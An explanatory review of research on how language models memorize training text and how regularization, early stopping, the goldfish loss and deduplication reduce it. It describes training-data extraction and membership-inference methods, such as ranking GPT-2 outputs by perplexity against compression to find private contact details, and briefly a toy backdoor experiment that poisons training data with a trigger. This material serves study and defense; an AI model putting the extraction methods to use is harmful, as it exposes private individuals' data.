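The researchers trained some models on number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and others on Wikipedia text. They corrupted a small part of the training data with either "noise", which shifted random tokens up or down by one, or a "backdoor", which replaced everything after a certain trigger with one repeated token. They then prompted the models and counted how often the next fifty tokens matched the corrupted version exactly. The percentages below are the share of corrupted sequences reproduced. The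 figure in brackets is accuracy for the number models (higher is better) and perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for the Wikipedia models (lower is better).

| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 34.7% (97.0) | 99.5% (97.0) | 13.1% (56.9) | 100% (63.2) |
| Spectral norm | 0.05% (96.8) | 99.8% (97.8) | 16.5% (57.6) | 16.5% (57.6) |
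| Loss truncation | 12.0% (95.3) | 99.2% (96.5) | 12.9% (57.3) | 13.6% (56.9) |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% (41.6) | 0.2% (36.4) | 0% (infinite) | 0% (infinite) |

Spectral norm regularization clearly succeeded only on noisy number sequences, where it nearly eliminated recall while barely reducing accuracy, but it added four hours to the training of a model with under a million parameters. Loss truncation cut recall by about two thirds in the same setting. Neither helped on noisy Wikipedia text, where loss truncation added more than three hours to training. Example-tied dropout stopped recall in every setting, but only by ruining the model's performance.

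For the number models, the researchers measured backdoor recall on held-out sequences, so a high score means the model learned the rule "after the trigger, repeat this token" and applied it to new cases. This is generalization, and there is no reason a measure against overfitting should stop it. The Wikipedia backdoor column may contain a mistake. It appears to show recall falling from 100% to about 15%, yet Sakarvadia and colleagues write that neither method substantially prevented memorization there. The spectral norm entries, including perplexity, are also almost identical to those for noise.

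They conclude that regularizers that don't work reliably in these small models are unlikely to work in full-size ones. But going from a few million parameters to many billions is a large step, and the corruptions were artificial, so the results show only that three more regularizers produced no general remedy. In the same comparison, a method that deletes selected parameters after training cut recall of noisy number sequences to 0.06% in six seconds.

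### When to stop fine-tuning

Overfitting is a more immediate risk in fine-tuning, where developers often train for several epochs on a few thousand private documents and routinely use early stopping. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tracked memorization during such training in eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples per dataset, using datasets that ranged from film reviews to medical abstracts. After every epoch, they gave the model the 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly.

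Recall rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its best value. Models chosen for the best validation perplexity had substantially higher recall than models chosen for the best task score, though the latter had much worse perplexity. This agrees with the Treebank result, in models up to 100,000 times as large.

Slack and Al Moubayed then tried a stopping rule based directly on recall. It measures how many runs of four, five or six tokens the model's output shares with the true continuation, in any order. In the epoch before the model memorized an example, that example usually scored well above the rest, so a high score gives early warning. Training stops when the average score over the training examples passes 20%.

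The rule worked fairly well, reducing average recall across the six models in the main comparison from 18.4% with no countermeasure to 8.3%. Task performance with the rule was 7.8% below the best, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "minimal performance loss". Another method penalized short phrases in which the fine-tuned model had become much more confident than the original. It reduced recall to 5.5% and the performance loss to 5.0%, but it requires running the original model throughout training.

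These numbers are weaker evidence because they count matches of only twenty tokens, while researchers usually require fifty. Without matched unseen text for comparison, we cannot tell how many matches were guesses. The reductions are also strangely regular. In all 18 combinations of model and task type, the stopping rule left almost exactly 45% of the original recall. Separate experiments on different models and data would normally vary more than that, so the exact figures need replication.

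Still, it seems true in general that stopping early can reduce memorization if the developer monitors it. That is practical with 5,000 examples, because the developer can test them all after each epoch, but much harder with the billions of documents in pretraining.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, attack recall at its source by changing what the model learns to predict. Their method, the goldfish loss, leaves a fixed fraction 1/k of the tokens out of the loss:

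goldfish loss = − (1 / number of tokens kept) × sum over kept tokens of ln p

The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

In a toy calculation from the paper, a model that gives 99.9% probability to each token of a memorized passage reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training omitted every third token and the model can guess the omitted ones with 95% probability, the chance falls to 1.06%. The protection is weaker for shorter passages. On the same assumptions, the model would reproduce a fifty-token passage 41% of the time. But 95% is generous for guessing ordinary prose. If the model could guess the omitted tokens only half the time, the chance for fifty tokens would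 be about one in 100,000. The goldfish loss should therefore work best on text that is hard to predict.

If training omitted tokens at random on every pass, a repeated passage would lose different tokens each time and the model would eventually learn all of it. Hans and colleagues make the same point about ordinary dropout. They therefore decide whether to omit a token by computing a hash, a number that depends only on the 13 tokens before it. Wherever the same 13 tokens appear, in any document, training omits the same next token. If the window is too short, the model might never learn common phrases. With a window of seven tokens, for example, it might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" is followed by "Power".

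In a deliberately extreme first test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. Despite weight decay, the model trained with the standard loss recalled 84 of the articles verbatim. The model trained with the goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation, recalled none, but it still reproduced scattered fragments at about twice the rate of a model that never saw the articles.

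The second test used a model of 1.1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens with 2,000 Wikipedia passages mixed in 50 times each. With a third or a quarter of the tokens omitted, the model's similarity scores mostly overlapped with those of a control model that hadn't seen the passages. When the version with a quarter omitted diverged from a passage, it did so at an omitted token 81% of the time, which is good evidence that the method works for the proposed reason.

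Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the model learns nothing from omitted tokens, so the version that omitted a quarter of them had to process 26.7 billion tokens to match standard training on 20 billion. With that extra text, it reached nearly the same validation loss as the standard model. Validation loss therefore could not be used to tell a method that blocks recall from one that doesn't. Similarly, on the Treebank, validation loss fell with no change in exposure.

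Xu and colleagues later tried the method at larger scale, training models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including excerpts from old books that appeared up to 128 times. They measured similarity with Rouge-L, which is 1 when the output contains all of the true text in order and about 0.18 for unrelated passages. After 128 repetitions, the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages. With only 2% of tokens omitted, the scores stayed below 0.4 and benchmark results held up. The similarity scores were still above the level for unrelated text, though, and tended to rise with model size and repetition.

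In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models of 70 and 405 billion parameters continued training on Wikipedia with a goldfish loss that omitted half the tokens, and exact recall fell to about the level for text they hadn't seen in that training. Recall rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorized the omitted tokens during its original training. The goldfish loss can't remove what a model already knows, so developers need to use it from the start. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were trained this way, and in the developers' tests their recall was at the level for unrelated text.

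Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes with no guarantee. An attacker who examines 30 possible continuations in parallel can recover more text than the ordinary prefix test, though the version that omits a third of the tokens resisted this attack well. Membership inference remains possible because the model still trains on most of each document. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a simple loss-based attack identified over 95% of the planted passages in the standard model and under 10% in the models with a third or a quarter of the tokens omitted. An attack that also considers how well the text compresses still identified more than 60%.

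Near-copies are the most important weakness for web text. *Apertus* reports that the model still recalled some passages that appear in slightly different versions. A change in punctuation or formatting alters the hash, so training can omit a token in one copy and include it in another, and the model can learn the whole passage from the copies together.

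## Memorization in large transformers before overfitting begins

In the Treebank experiment, the planted number was already the most probable candidate when test loss was lowest, but the network had only about 600,000 parameters. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, looked for the same pattern in transformers up to 20,000 times as large. Their experiments support a narrower claim than the title, which seems to refute the idea that overfitting causes memorization. Stronger evidence comes from studies that checked whether models could reproduce whole passages.

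### Counting correct guesses

Tirumala and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, with weight decay and dropout switched off. They used WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a 39-billion-token corpus that other researchers had assembled for an earlier model, RoBERTa. At each position in the training text, they gave the model the true preceding words and checked whether its most probable next token was the right one:

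M = tokens guessed correctly / all tokens in the training text

WikiText-103 is small enough to train models on for many passes. The researchers treated overfitting as starting at the first epoch when validation perplexity rose, and compared M before that point across model sizes. Larger models generally had a higher M. They also needed fewer passes to reach a given M, even when all the models used the same learning rate. Tirumala and colleagues conclude that overfitting alone can't fully explain how memorization changes with model size, a more modest claim than their title, "Memorization Without Overfitting," suggests.

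M is accuracy on the training text, as they acknowledge. In an appendix they add that it ignores how confident the model is and doesn't account for duplicates. The bigger problem is that a model predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never read, and larger models are better at this. We would therefore expect larger models to reach a higher M before overfitting even if none of the models had memorized a single passage. M does not correct for this, unlike the counterfactual scores of Zhang and colleagues.

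Their results on the larger corpus may reflect memorization even less. Repeated passes over it required too much compute, so they measured M on each batch as the model trained on it. If they did this before each update, as is usual because training computes those predictions anyway, M during the first pass was accuracy on text the model had not yet trained on.

High values of M must reflect memorization, because no model could guess 90% of the tokens in unfamiliar prose. The models reached 90% after enough passes over WikiText-103. However, a model with 90% accuracy may still reproduce few complete passages. If the errors fell at random, the chance of fifty correct tokens in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Tirumala and colleagues found that the average run of correct tokens was far shorter than the average text, which was 430 tokens long.

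In one of their side experiments, which may matter more for privacy, a 355-million-parameter model learned nouns, names and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. Names and numbers are hard to guess from context, so getting them right is better evidence of memorization than overall accuracy. However, the researchers don't say how much of this learning happened before overfitting.

### Passages extracted from GPT-2

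Evidence of word-for-word recall in a large model that wasn't obviously overfitted had appeared two years earlier. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted memorized text from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of web text. The paper reports that GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% lower than its test loss, but doesn't give the losses themselves. GPT-2's developers, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the model "still underfits" its training data, meaning that it could usefully have fitted the data more closely.

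A 10% gap is small by the standards of the field but still allows a lot of memorization. If the test loss were 2.5 nats per token, the gap would be 0.25 nats. By the limit given earlier, up to a tenth of the documents could then have a loss at least 2.4 nats lower because they were in the training data.

In the attack, Carlini and colleagues first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each, a third of them continuing short snippets from the web. They then ranked the texts by how likely they seemed to be memorized. One of the most effective rankings compared GPT-2's perplexity on a text with the text's size after file compression. A text that GPT-2 predicts easily but that compresses poorly is probably memorized. Text that repeats one phrase is also easy to predict, but it compresses well, so this ranking does not flag it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates from 18 combinations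 of generation method and ranking, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorized, including 67% of the candidates from the best combination.

Much of the memorized text was licences, news headlines and log files. But 32 of the texts contained contact details, half of them for private individuals, and 21 contained random sequences with at least 50 bits of entropy. The chance of guessing such a sequence is at most one in 10¹⁵, so luck can be ruled out for these 21 without a matched sample of unseen text.

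OpenAI trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on the same data, and training loss was roughly 10% lower than test loss for all of them. Yet in one test, the largest model memorized over 18 times as much as the smallest, which has 124 million parameters. A developer who looked only at the gap between training and test loss would have judged the models equally safe.

Carlini and colleagues stress in their abstract that each of their main examples came from just one training document, but one document can expose a model to the same text many times. The random strings they list each appeared between 10 and 311 times within their document, and GPT-2 was trained on every document about 12 times, which makes about 120 exposures for even the rarest string. One document also repeated a set of Reddit links, some more often than others. The largest model could produce every link that appeared 33 times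 or more (about 400 exposures) and none that appeared 17 times or fewer.

GPT-2 therefore shows that a model can recall text verbatim with a modest train-test gap and no sign that training went on too long, though this leaves open what happens when a model reads its data only once.

### Recall across the Pythia models

The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same publicly available order, which is roughly one pass over the original dataset. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

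The researchers wanted to know whether a small model, which is cheaper to train, could be used to predict which sequences a large one would memorize. The 70-million-parameter model could not be used this way, because although the 12-billion-parameter model recalled 95.6% of the sequences that the smaller model recalled, these made up only 19.7% of all the sequences that the larger model recalled. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed a fifth of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model recalled. Dividing 95.6% by 19.7% shows that the largest model recalled about five times as many sequences as the smallest, a comparison the researchers don't discuss.

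Biderman and colleagues had no unseen text for comparison, and 32 tokens is a shorter test than the usual fifty, so some of these matches are guesses. But guessing alone doesn't explain the results well. If a model had a fixed chance of getting each token right, the number of sequences would fall smoothly as the number of matching tokens rose, and complete matches would be rare. Instead there was a large spike at complete matches. Models tend to reproduce a memorized sequence whole, which can't be seen from an average like M.

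They also asked whether a developer could test a model partway through training. They used only the first 23 million sequences, which every saved version of the model had already read. Of these sequences, the 12-billion-parameter model could recall, after 16% of training, half of those it would recall at the end. It recalled the rest only later, possibly because the data contained later copies of them or because the model got better at completing predictable text.

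### Does memorization happen early?

Two later studies put the start of memorization much earlier. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested 112 saved versions of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 1.2 million document openings with the same 32-token test. The final model recalled 2.19% of them, half of which it had first recalled within the first 6% of training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that in Pythia-1B, the loss on sequences that the finished model could recall diverged from the loss on comparison sequences within the first 1% of training. Memorization and basic grammar appeared at about the same time, which would contradict the idea that memorization begins when useful learning ends.

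The order of the training data is a problem for both studies. In a single pass over shuffled documents, a model that is 6% of the way through training has read roughly 6% of them, so reading those documents can't explain how it already recalls half of the sequences it will recall by the end. It must have seen copies elsewhere, or the text must have been easy to guess. Leybzon and Kervadec removed duplicates from their sample, but copies could remain in the rest of the training data. More than 1,100 sequences passed their test at every saved version after the untrained one, including the version saved less than 1% of the way through training.

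The Pythia result has the same weakness for rare text. The "recollected" sequences appear at most five times in the data. Their loss separated from that of the comparison group after 1,000 steps, when the chance that the model had read a given sequence even once was under 4%. A more likely explanation than early memorization is that text the model will eventually recall is easier to predict from the start. So there is good evidence that memorization can begin before overfitting, but not that most of it happens in the first few percent of training.

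### Forgetting and recency

Models also forget some of what they have memorized. Tirumala and colleagues trained models on a validation set once, then returned to the usual data. Accuracy on the validation set dropped quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher for larger models. They interpret this to mean that larger models forget less.

Like M, the baseline could largely reflect skill at guessing, and larger models guess better. The baseline hardly changed when the researchers inserted the text at different points in training, which fits this explanation. Inserting the text several times did raise it by about a percentage point, so some of the baseline is memory.

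*Don't Forget!* offers an explanation of why some sequences fade and others last. Each training update moves the parameters, and the researchers split its effect on the loss of a given sequence into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the sequence's loss responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the update moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on that sequence. In Pythia-1B, the update from training on a sequence had an average alignment with that sequence of 0.3 to 0.4 for eventually memorized sequences with many copies, about 0.25 for memorized sequences with few copies, and 0.18 for sequences the model never memorized. Updates from other text had negative alignment with the heavily copied sequences, so ordinary training kept erasing them. For the rare memorized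 sequences, this alignment was close to zero. The rare sequences seem to be stored in parameter directions that other updates barely change, which would explain how a model can retain them without seeing them again.

This analysis covers only 32 sequences of each kind and estimates the updates from saved versions of the model, so its figures are approximate. Its results match Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less, but contradict their finding that larger models memorize faster.

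Some apparent forgetting may come from the test itself. Leybzon and Kervadec found that sequences commonly went through 15 to 20 separate spells of recall during training. A borderline sequence can pass an exact-match test in one saved version of the model and fail it in the next. *Don't Forget!* re-ran Biderman and colleagues' test on sequences already listed as memorized, and 10–20% failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

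Leybzon and Kervadec's short 2026 paper, *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, followed OLMo-2 13B through training and found a strong recency effect. Text from the final "cooldown" phase was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times. The end of training is therefore a poor place for sensitive documents, and Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend the middle. They also report a jump in recall at the final checkpoint. As they partly acknowledge, this is mostly an artifact of looking only at sequences that the final model recalled. Selecting the sequences that any other checkpoint recalled produces the same jump there.

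*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-controlled measurement of what a model retains from reading a document once. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing a tiny share of the data with new documents. The new documents came from 7,814 matched pairs, and they flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. They compared the resulting model with the officially released one, which had read the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

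Training once on a new document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token more than that of a paired document left out of training. Over fifty tokens, the difference is 1.1 nats, which makes a passage about three times as likely. The probability of a passage of ordinary prose might rise from 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁴, which is still far too low for extraction. Log-probabilities shifted slightly across the whole population of documents, with no separate group of strongly memorized ones. However, this main comparison used 4,832 pairs, and if a model memorizes one document in 10,000, the sample would probably contain none.

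Banaei and colleagues also found that forgetting can go undetected if memorization is measured only at the end. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates gained 0.084 nats per token at their peak and kept about 21% of that gain. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained only 0.022 but kept 82%. Both ended up near 0.018 because early documents gain more at first and the learning rate falls to zero over this stage. The OLMo-2 13B result need not conflict with this, since it compares the final phase with everything before it and measures extraction, not probability.

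ArXiv papers that the researchers had *not* inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase was nearly twice the effect of training on the paper itself. A study without held-out partners would have counted both effects as memorization, which is a risk with any measure like M.

### One pass through the data

Developers of large models often train on most of their data only once, so the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between training and validation loss, may never appear. This is partly because the training program computes the loss on each batch before updating the model on it. Apart from duplicates, the training loss reported during a first pass is therefore a loss on new text, and it stays close to validation loss no matter how much the model memorizes afterwards. To measure the true gap, developers have to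 run the finished model on training text again. A sample is enough to estimate the average gap, but finding all the memorized passages requires checking all the training data, which Biderman and colleagues estimate takes about a third as much compute as training.

Even when training data is repeated, validation loss can take many epochs to start rising. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained models of 146 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens and got the best validation loss after 59 epochs. A rule to stop when validation loss rises would have allowed training on every document 59 times. The rule would never stop the training of a model that goes through trillions of tokens once.

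Single-pass training does offer some protection by limiting what a model learns from text that really appears only once, as Banaei and colleagues' measurements suggest. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models of about 3 billion parameters needed non-trivial repetition before they memorized excerpts from old books. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted OLMo 3, a newer open model, with passages from its training data. The model reproduced the continuation in 0.2% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the data and in 2.8% when it occurred ten times or more. The lower figure represents only about two successes, from 86 prompts with ten attempts each. It doesn't show that a model never recalls text it has read once, and the sample is too small to estimate how often it does.

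Loss can also mislead in the opposite direction. Developers sometimes merge several versions of a model by averaging their parameters. In the OLMo-2 13B study, the merged models had losses that suggested less overfitting, but it was often easier to extract training text from them than from any of the original versions. The published abstract gives no figures for the size of this effect. A developer who relied on loss would probably not notice the problem.

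Without a warning sign to rely on, Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text near the beginning of training, so that the developer can test for recall early and abandon the run if necessary. But in their own results, a test at 16% of training would miss half of what the finished model recalls, which makes this an unattractive safeguard. *Position* cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily around 10–20% through training, which is another reason not to put sensitive text there.

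Even in one pass over a dataset, a model trains many times on any passage that is duplicated many times. Validation loss can keep falling throughout the pass, and stopping early would reduce this repetition only by cutting short the model's other training too.

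## Training on deduplicated text

Deduplication removes repeated text before training, so the model trains less on passages that had many copies and as much as before on everything else. Stopping training early, by contrast, reduces exposure to every passage. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes deduplication as standard practice. In experiments, it has reduced average recall far more than weight decay or dropout did, but it barely protected some passages.

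Raw web text contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) examined C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence of advice about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. Software that fills in templates produced much of the repeated text, such as flight offers that differ only in their cities and dates.

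### Finding the copies

Comparing every page in C4 with every other would take about 65 million billion comparisons, so developers need shortcuts. Lee and colleagues used two.

The first finds exact repeats with a suffix array. The program joins all the documents into one enormous string and sorts its suffixes alphabetically, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. For the word "banana" the sorted list is

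a (6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3)

with the starting position of each suffix in brackets. Repeated strings always end up next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur at positions 4 and 2. One pass down the list, comparing each entry with the next, therefore finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues looked for repeats of at least fifty tokens and cut out the extra copies, leaving the rest of each document in place.

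The second method, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It treats a document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive tokens and measures how much two such sets overlap:

s = runs found in both documents / runs found in either

Computing s for every pair would again be too slow, so the program reduces each document to a list of numbers. A hash function turns every five-token run into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 of these numbers per document, which amounts to 450 groups of 20, and picked out pairs that agreed on all 20 numbers in at least one group. The probability of this is

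P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

or 1.6% for s = 0.6, 30% for s = 0.7 and 99.5% for s = 0.8. For each pair it picked out, the program then computed the edit distance, and counted the two as duplicates if the distance was less than a fifth of the longer document's length. It removed duplicates whole.

Each method misses things that the other catches. Two of the flight offers in C4 share a template, but one is for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Names and dates interrupt the shared wording so often that no fifty tokens in a row match, so the suffix array finds nothing, but MinHash did pair the two pages. The suffix array easily finds the wedding sentence, but if two otherwise unrelated pages of average length both contain it, s is only about 0.09 and MinHash will practically never pair them.

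Both methods miss some repeats. If two otherwise different pages quote the same paragraph with a few words changed, they have no long exact match and overlap too little to be flagged. A phone number or an email address is much shorter than fifty tokens, so it can remain on any number of pages.

Exact matching removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. MinHash marked 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% in RealNews as near-duplicates.

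### Recall before and after

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens with no prompt. They counted a generated token as memorized if it was part of a run of at least fifty tokens that appeared in the training data. The table shows the share of memorized tokens.

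| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicates | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without exact repeats | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced memorized output by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch and 6 to 9 after two. In the two models trained on deduplicated data, memorized output rose during the second epoch. This may be noise, since there was only one model of each kind, but we would expect a rise because a second epoch repeats every passage that deduplication had left with a single copy.

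Models trained on deduplicated text still reproduced some training data when prompted. Lee and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the documents had near-duplicates in the original data, the model trained on that data closely matched the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often for these documents than for unique ones.

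Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested two of the same models, one trained on the original data and one trained without exact repeats. They generated a million texts from each and counted the distinct 400-character sequences that also occurred in the training data. The first model produced 1,427,212 of them, about 21 times as many as the second, which produced 68,090. These were about one in 700 and one in 14,000, respectively, of all the 400-character sequences in the training data.

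They also tested three attacks that try to tell the copied sequences from new text. Deduplication made two of them much weaker (AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68). The third, which compares the model's perplexity with that of a second model, barely changed (0.88 to 0.87). A model trained on deduplicated text outputs training passages much less often, but when it does, an attacker can still recognize them.

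### How recall grows with the number of copies

Kandpal and colleagues also measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate a passage without a prompt, and how that rate varies with the number of copies in the training data. On average, the models generated a 100-character sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, so the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies over this range. A model that drew passages at random from its training data would generate the ten-copy sequence only ten times as often.

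Deduplication works much better than early stopping because the rate at which a model generates a passage grows steeply with the number of copies. Training the smallest model for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the rate at which it generated training text, regardless of how many copies there were. Halving the length of training would therefore cut the rate to about a third for every passage, but would also make the model somewhat worse. Removing nine out of ten copies of a passage cuts its rate by a factor of 1,000.

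Kandpal and colleagues report that attacks have near-chance accuracy, measured by AUC, on sequences that occur only once. But when they allowed only 0.1% of new text to be wrongly flagged as training data, the strongest attack still identified 10% of the once-seen sequences in the model's output, a hundred times the rate expected from guessing. It identified 60% of sequences with many copies.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used prompts instead. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on sequences from its own training data, a public collection of 825 gigabytes called The Pile. An ordinary random sample would contain hardly any heavily repeated text, so they drew 1,000 sequences for each range of copy counts, from a few copies up to about 900. They gave the model everything except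 the last fifty tokens and checked whether it produced those exactly. The results followed a log-linear relation:

share of sequences recalled ≈ a + b × log(number of copies)

Each doubling of the number of copies in the training data raises the share of sequences a model reproduces by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 2 copies to 4 adds about as much as going from 200 to 400. The 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of sequences with 100 copies when given 150 tokens of context.

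Guessing explains only a little of this. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on different data, completed about 6% of the test sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2 XL may have memorized some of its 6% too, since OpenAI's data could well have contained the same licences and famous quotations.

Kandpal and colleagues count how often a passage appears in unprompted output, and find that this grows with the cube of the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues measure the share of passages a model can complete, which grows with the logarithm of the number of copies and can't exceed 100%. Both results make sense if the probability of recalling any one passage rises steeply with its copies, but the number of copies needed varies enormously between passages. Consistent with this variation, Carlini and colleagues found text with thousands of copies that the largest model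 failed to complete exactly, and rare text that it completed, though the rare text was mostly easy to continue.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that other training updates can erase the memorization of heavily duplicated sequences. This may be why a model needs to see so many copies of some text to memorize it. If so, deduplication lets ordinary training erase what the model learned from that text.

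Recall does not rise steadily with the number of copies in every model. T5, a Google model that learns to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, was less likely to recall sequences with 159 to 196 copies than those with 138 to 158. Most of the sequences in the 138-to-158 group were largely blank space, which is easy to fill in. Meta's OPT models, whose training data had been deduplicated, recalled far less of The Pile than GPT-Neo did. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT recalled a smaller share than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Deduplication may explain this gap, but OPT's data also differed from The Pile in other ways, and Carlini and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

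### Near-copies that survive

Carlini and colleagues also ran their prompt test on the three models from Lee and colleagues' study. For text with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, exact deduplication reduced recall from 3.6% to 1.2%. It helped for text with up to about 100 copies but not beyond that. Recall was highest for text with more than about 400 copies, although the filter should have reduced each of these passages to one copy.

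The likely reason is that text with hundreds of exact copies usually has many inexact ones too. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much inexact copies contribute to memorization. They generated 100-token canaries with a language model and gave each a 50% chance of going into the training data, along with several altered versions of it. They continued training four existing models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and ran a membership attack on the canaries. They then repeated the experiment with exact copies and worked out how many would make the attack equally successful. Dividing that number by the number of altered versions gives the value of one altered version as a fraction of an exact copy.

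With ten of the 100 tokens replaced at random, an altered version contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. With fifty replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. With a random token inserted after every twenty, the figure was 0.83. Replacing words with plausible alternatives produced only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random ones, so preserving the meaning made little difference. The models seem to memorize specific tokens in order, and can assemble a passage from versions that each preserve different parts of it.

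An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), shows how easily such text gets past a filter. Changing four evenly spaced tokens in every hundred is enough to avoid any fifty-token match. A membership attack had an AUC of 0.87 on canaries with ten versions altered this way in the data, against 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with only one. The researchers propose that authors could hide slightly varied "copyright traps" in their work and later test whether a model had trained on it.

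Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a large training set whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has, on average, about 3,000 more versions that differ in at most a tenth of their tokens, and over 20,000 that differ in at most half.

Even a filter that removed every exact match would leave a model able to recall much of this text. The retrained model in *Train Once, Answer All* had seen no verbatim copy of the 1,000 test passages, yet it completed 74.4% of them word for word. These passages were mostly predictable boilerplate, so the figure would be lower for ordinary prose, and some completions may be guesses rather than recall.

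### Text that appears only once

Three studies from 2025 suggest that repetition is not the only cause of memorization, and that some would remain even after perfect deduplication, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed sequences that appeared only once in the deduplicated training data of Pythia-1B and another open model, Amber-7B. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only sequences that a file-compression program could not shrink much. At many points in training, they prompted the models with 32 tokens from a sequence and measured the edit distance between the output and the next 64 tokens. The models never came close to recalling the vast majority of these sequences. But once a model could recall a sequence, it tended to keep recalling it, and it reproduced some sequences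 later in training that it had failed to reproduce at an earlier point, without further exposure to them.

Duan and colleagues call these latent memories, and tried to recover them early. They added small random numbers to all the parameters of the earlier model, did this 200 times and kept the best output. This recovered many sequences that the model would recall later in training, but not sequences that it never came to recall or had not yet seen. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model did not work. A prefix test can therefore miss a sequence that is recoverable from the parameters. The loss on such a sequence is already unusually low, so developers can use it to look for these cases.

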